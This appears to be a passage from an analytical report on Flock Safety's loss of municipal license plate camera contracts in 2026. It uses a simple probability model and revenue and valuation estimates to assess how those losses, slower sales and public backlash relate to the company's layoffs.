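Most of Flock's customers have stayed. Even if all 284 ended contracts were with Flock, they would equal less than 6% of the 5,000 communities that Flock says use its products, a count that includes some private customers.

Cities that keep their contracts usually do so because police find the cameras useful. Officials in Milford, Connecticut, faced calls to drop the cameras, but the city's police had said they help solve crimes. City leaders set up a committee that will meet about twice a year to review how police use the technology, News 12 reported.

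East Hampton, a village on Long Island, added a camera in August 2026. *Accept Flock Camera, Appoint Task Force* (Hartnett, 2026) reports that a local foundation donated $12,000 for it. At Kingston's rates, that would pay for one camera for almost four years. A donation also removes the cost argument that led Kingston and others to leave. The village board appointed a task force to advise on the cameras, but it is not very independent because its four members include the mayor and the police chief.

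Cities that use several Flock products may find it harder to leave because they would have to replace more than their plate readers. Berkeley's police oversight board warned that new contracts would put the department's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video and drones on one company's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

Flock argues that cities that leave lose an investigative tool without solving the problems that worried them. A spokesperson told Gioino that these cities were "doing themselves a disservice" and that Flock could adjust its system to any community's laws. Some former customers partly agree. Windsor, Connecticut, said the cameras had contributed valuable information but were only one part of its approach to public safety.

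### What each departure does to the network

When a city ends its contract, every department that could search its cameras loses access to them. Brian Hofer, the executive director of Secure Justice, told reporters that cancellations weaken the network because they leave agencies with fewer places to search. Richmond's mayor gave this as a reason for leaving, calling the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had dropped it. Henrico County, which borders Richmond, voted the same month to end its contract early.

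A simple model with assumed numbers shows how much removing cameras reduces the chance of recording a stolen car. Suppose the car crosses 10 road segments, each with a 10% chance of having a camera. Its chance of passing all 10 unrecorded is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one camera records it is about 65%. If a fifth of the cameras are removed, the chance of a camera on each segment falls to 8%, and the chance of recording the car falls to about 57%.

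One sighting is enough for a hot-list alert, but police need at least two to work out which way a car was heading. With fewer cameras, the chance of getting two sightings falls faster than the chance of getting one.

| Chance of a camera on each segment | Seen at least once | Seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 9.7% (3% of cameras gone) | 64% | 25% |
| 8% (a fifth gone) | 57% | 19% |
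| 5% (half gone) | 40% | 9% |

The second row is probably closest to the situation nationwide. Dallas's national searches in 2025 covered an average of fewer than 12 cameras per network. If the 284 departing governments had 12 each, they removed about 3,400 cameras, or just under 3% of the more than 120,000 that Flock operates. The share could be higher, since cities the size of El Paso have many more than 12.

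But the model spreads the losses evenly, and real departures come in clusters. When neighboring governments leave together, as Richmond and Henrico County are doing, police in the area may be in the bottom row even though the national total has barely changed. Local detectives need nearby cameras most, because most car thieves don't drive across the country. New customers in another state may keep Flock's total growing without helping those detectives much.

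## How far lost contracts explain the lost jobs

Most of the cities that left Flock were small customers. Even on a generous estimate, the lost subscriptions made up less than a tenth of Flock's revenue, while the company cut more than a third of its staff. Sales that Flock expected but did not make probably explain much of the difference.

### How Flock earns and spends

Customers pay a yearly subscription for each camera, which covers maintenance, software updates and picture storage. Sacra's *Flock Safety*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the price as $2,400 in one place and $2,500 in another, plus a one-time installation fee of $300 to $350. Kingston paid about $3,075 per camera, so $3,000 is a reasonable round figure.

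Under this model, Flock pays up front to build each camera and send a crew to put it on a pole, and the installation fee probably doesn't cover the cost. A customer who stays for five years repays that spending many times over, but one who leaves after a year may not cover it.

Flock also spent heavily on growth. In March 2025 it said it would use new investment for research and American manufacturing, including a 100,000-square-foot plant in Georgia (Flock Safety, *Accelerating Innovation*, 2025). Axios (2026) reported that Flock had bought the drone company Aerodome in 2024 for an estimated $300 million. Much of the cost of a factory or a drone program stays the same no matter how many customers sign up.

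Police are now Flock's main customers. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026) gives The Guardian's figures of more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies and nearly 1,000 businesses. Sacra's figure of about 40% of revenue from homeowners' associations looks out of date, because Gioino gives almost the same share for Flock's first four years, before police contracts came to dominate.

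The usual measure of a subscription business is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions. Flock has published only two recent figures for this, and the others are Sacra's estimates.

| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $285 million | Sacra's estimate |
| March 2025 | Over $300 million | Flock |
| October 2025 | $450 million | Sacra's estimate |
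| End of 2025 | $469 million | Sacra's estimate |
| March 2026 | $500 million | Sacra's estimate |
| First half of 2026 | Over $500 million | Flock |

At $3,000 each, 120,000 cameras would bring in $360 million a year, or about 72% of $500 million. Video cameras, drones, gunshot detectors and software would account for the rest. Flock told Fortune that products other than plate readers bring in over half of its new revenue. This is consistent with the estimate because most existing subscriptions are older.

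### One funding round with two valuations

Flock raised $275 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The round was one of the five biggest venture capital raises by an Atlanta company in five years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

The two later valuations, Primack's $8.4 billion and Fortune's $8.3 billion, almost certainly describe the same round in April 2026. Fortune's article came out in August, but it says Flock provided the figures in April. Sacra traces the $8.4 billion to roughly $200 million in newly authorized shares, priced about 6% above those sold in 2025. A 6% rise on the 2025 valuation of $7.5 billion gives $7.95 billion, and adding the new shares gives $8.15 billion. Shares issued to employees between the two rounds could account for the rest. The $100 million difference between Primack's and Fortune's figures could easily come from counting different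 shares.

The $500 million that Flock said it had raised is harder to explain. Sacra lists $686 million in total funding as of 2024, and the $275 million round in 2025 would have brought that to about $961 million. Adding $500 million would make almost $1.5 billion, yet Flock told Fortune it had raised $1.2 billion in total. So only about $240 million of the $500 million may have been new money for the company, which is close to Sacra's figure of $200 million. The rest could be the 2025 round counted again, or money paid to employees and early investors for their shares, neither of which would have given Flock more cash in 2026.

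Investors had also become more cautious. Between the two rounds, recurring revenue grew by about two-thirds, but the share price rose only 6%. The valuation fell from about 25 times recurring revenue in 2025 to about 17 times in April 2026. Investors may have been valuing all software companies lower by then, but they were clearly not paying for another year of growth like 2025.

### Why a company raises money and then cuts jobs

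It may look odd for a company to raise hundreds of millions of dollars and then, five months later, pay people to leave.

A startup raises money to cover its losses until sales catch up with spending. If sales grow more slowly than planned, the money runs out sooner. Flock has not published its cash balance or its losses, so this example uses assumed numbers. A company with $240 million in the bank that plans to spend $10 million a month more than it takes in can continue for two years. If its income is $5 million a month below plan, the money lasts only 16 months.

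Cutting $5 million a month from the payroll would restore the two years. At $150,000 a person per year, that means cutting about 400 jobs. The salary is plausible for Flock, which offered $100,000 to $150,000 for a junior wireless engineer and $200,000 to $250,000 for a director on a job board run by the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Flock could have asked investors for more money instead, but after a bad summer they would probably have insisted on a lower share price.

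### What the departing cities paid

The simplest estimate of the direct loss starts with the 165 contract endings that Secure Justice had counted for 2026 by late August. If each customer had 25 cameras at $3,000 a year, Flock lost about $12.4 million in yearly revenue. That is about 2.5% of the $500 million Flock reported in 2026, or 4% of the $300 million figure from early 2025.

By December, Secure Justice had counted nearly 300 state and local governments that had canceled or declined to renew their Flock contracts since January, according to *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (Overcash, 2026).

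Twenty-five cameras per customer is a little high. Dividing 120,000 cameras by the roughly 5,800 agencies and businesses in The Guardian's figures gives about 21 each, or fewer if that customer count leaves out homeowners' associations. The Dallas searches covered an average of fewer than 12 cameras per network. But departing customers could average more cameras than customers overall, since they include cities such as El Paso, with 150 cameras.

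| Case | Endings | Cameras each | Price per camera | Yearly loss | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 165 | 12 | $2,400 | $4.8 million | 1% |
| Simplest estimate | 165 | 25 | $3,000 | $12.4 million | 2.5% |
| Updated | 300 | 21 | $3,000 | $18.9 million | 3.8% |
| High | 300 | 40 | $3,000 | $36 million | 7.2% |

The high case assumes that departing cities had nearly twice the average number of cameras or bought other Flock products. New Hanover County, North Carolina, for example, had a $219,000 surveillance contract and ended only the part for stationary plate readers. The high case would also mean that Flock had lost 12,000 cameras, a tenth of its network, so the true figure is probably lower.

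The two rounds of cuts removed about 661 jobs. Even at an average salary of $100,000, without benefits, the cuts save Flock about $66 million a year. That is almost twice the loss in the high case and more than three times the updated estimate. Flock also no longer has to maintain the cameras it lost, and some departing cities, such as Richmond, Virginia, will keep paying until 2027.

WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026) links the layoffs to the canceled contracts in its headline. The connection is reasonable, but those contracts alone brought in far too little to pay 661 people. Flock may also have wanted to reduce earlier losses, or may have expected many more cities to leave.

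### Sales that did not happen

Sacra's estimates suggest that growth slowed before most of the contracts ended. Flock added $184 million in recurring revenue in 2025, or about $15 million a month. In the first three months of 2026 it added $31 million, or about $10 million a month. If it had continued at that pace all year, it would have added about $60 million less than in 2025.

Lost contracts explain little of that early slowdown. The San Francisco Standard, which Gioino cites, found 39 terminations in the first five months of 2026. At 21 cameras per contract, those terminations would have cost Flock about $2.5 million a year. Langley told Fortune that terminations were not affecting the business, and this estimate mostly supports his claim for those months.

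These are outside estimates, though, and three months is a short period. Many local governments start their budget year in July or October, so a slow winter may be normal for Flock. The slower growth that the founders cited in December is firmer evidence that sales disappointed. A story from the news site Now Georgia, distributed by the Associated Press, describes the growth as slower than expected, which matters because companies hire for the growth they expect.

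The backlash could have slowed sales without ending any contracts. A list of lost contracts would not include a town that considered Flock's cameras and decided against them, or a police department that put off buying drones until after an election.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. One agency had already committed at least $30 million to expanding the network, according to Overcash. The Texas Tribune identified $10.9 million in approved grants for camera subscriptions running into 2027. The pause put almost as much money at risk as all 165 departures in the simplest estimate, though the grants cover more than a year. Flock let some of the affected customers keep their cameras for 90 days without paying, and offered some the chance to leave without a penalty if the money did not return.

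Customers who delay a renewal or payment may still count as customers, but the delay leaves Flock with less money to pay its staff. Large customers can also use the controversy to bargain. In July, Los Angeles police were renegotiating their agreement with Flock over who owns the data.

Legal and security costs probably matter less, though Flock has published no figures for them. Many of the lawsuits over its cameras are against cities, not the company. Flock also paid for an outside security review and new log-in protections. Such work can be expensive, but much of it is a one-time cost, while a layoff saves money every year.

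### A view from the sales side

Jonathan Paz worked for Flock as a government affairs manager a couple of years before the cuts. His job was to represent the company at public hearings and persuade cities to buy its cameras. In 404 Media's *Why a Flock Worker Quit*, he says he joined enthusiastically because he believed the cameras were for finding missing people, but later became disillusioned. The headline quotes him as saying "They lied."

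Paz was running for Congress in Massachusetts when 404 Media published the interview, and a candidate can gain from attacking an unpopular company. He also left too early to know why Flock cut jobs in 2026. His account is more useful as a description of how Flock sells. Someone has to attend the hearing, answer residents' questions and win over a majority of the council, often for a contract worth tens of thousands of dollars a year. Angry residents make each sale harder and more likely to fail. For a company that relies on this kind of selling, the backlash would hurt new business well before most existing customers left.

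### Other explanations for the cuts

The backlash explains the timing best. Flock offered buyouts on September 18, after losing 90 local governments as customers in a month. Slower growth, the reason DiRienzo and most other reporters gave in December, is consistent with this explanation because residents' anger is one reason growth slows.

Overcash calls the danger "political concentration risk." Flock's thousands of customers all depended on the public's tolerance of the same product, even though having so many seemed to protect the company from the loss of any one. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how much of the slowdown came from politics.

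Tight police budgets may be one of the industry-wide difficulties that the founders mentioned but did not specify. Sacra reports that 94% of police spending goes to labor costs, so Flock competes with everything else a department buys for the remaining 6%.

Flock may have hired too many people, but that isn't obvious from its revenue. Its staff grew by nearly 80%, from just over 900 in April 2024 to around 1,600 before the cuts. Recurring revenue roughly tripled between the end of 2023 and early 2026, by Sacra's estimates, so revenue per employee rose. If Flock did overhire, it must have been hiring for sales it expected later. Managers planning for another year of 65% growth would have needed engineers, installers and salespeople in place before the revenue arrived. Flock was still advertising jobs around the time it prepared the buyout offer.

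Flock faces competition, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the backlash. When Andreessen Horowitz invested in 2021, two of its partners called Flock "effectively the only game in town." By 2026, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada were trying to profit from Flock's troubles, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension with Flock in 2025, and the city later gave Axon a one-year contract worth $150,000. The two amounts may cover different numbers of cameras and years, so they do not show that Axon was cheaper.

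404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found only a handful of cities that had switched from Flock to Axon. Those cities are already included in the contract endings, so adding them as a separate loss would count them twice. Competition probably hurt Flock more by giving undecided cities an alternative. Some privacy experts told Fortune that certain rivals disclose even less than Flock about the data they collect (Gioino, 2026, *Flock Safety has been a venture darling*).

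The drone reorganization may have eliminated some duplicate jobs, but it is unlikely to account for many of the 391 lost jobs. Flock calls drones its fastest-growing product, and companies usually protect such products by cutting elsewhere. The reorganization looks more like a decision about where to put the remaining staff.

Neither the founders nor any of the coverage attributed the cuts to AI doing employees' work, though for a company that sells AI, that reason would have been less embarrassing than slow growth. Flock's use of AI may have made some jobs easier to cut, but there is no public evidence that it did.

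### What Flock plans to sell next

Flock sells drones that police can send to an emergency call before officers arrive and that businesses can use for automated security. A drone sent to a reported burglary is easier to defend than a camera that records every car, because someone has asked for help at a particular place. But police departments are still the likely buyers, and the councils that decide on camera contracts often have to approve drone purchases too. Residents who do not trust Flock with their license plate data may also object to its drones flying over their property.

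The plate reader with stronger guardrails was due within weeks of the December layoffs, but Now Georgia noted that Flock had not specified how the guardrails would work. Primack reported that the company also planned products for the "public good" unrelated to crime. Flock did not say what they were or who would pay for them. Such products could help Flock sell to city departments other than the police, but it would face new competitors there.

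Flock also sells its full range through a single subscription called Safe City. Selling a city drones and video as well as plate readers raises the value of each contract and makes it harder for the city to leave, but Flock loses more revenue when a city cancels.

### Signs of recovery or decline

Higher annual recurring revenue would be the clearest sign of recovery. Flock announced when it passed $300 million and $500 million, so investors will notice if it stops reporting milestones. Net revenue retention would be a better measure. It compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, so it could fall even while Flock kept adding small towns. If it is above 100%, the remaining customers are buying enough extra products to make up for those who left.

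The direct loss will also turn out smaller than the table suggests if cities that suspended their cameras in the autumn turn them back on in 2027. In April 2026, before the worst of the cancellations, a Flock spokesperson told Axios that some other cities had done this, naming Richmond, California, and Florence, Oregon.

Texas will be an early test because the 90-day payment breaks there should begin to run out around the end of 2026. Those customers will then have to pay, find other funding or leave. In November, state lawmakers introduced a bill for their 2027 session that could restrict the use of plate readers or the grants that pay for them. If it passes, Flock could lose revenue even in cities where nobody has complained.

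If Flock sold new shares below the April 2026 price or cut more jobs, that would suggest sales had not recovered. The founders promised faster growth in 2027, but they will have to achieve it with about 1,000 people.
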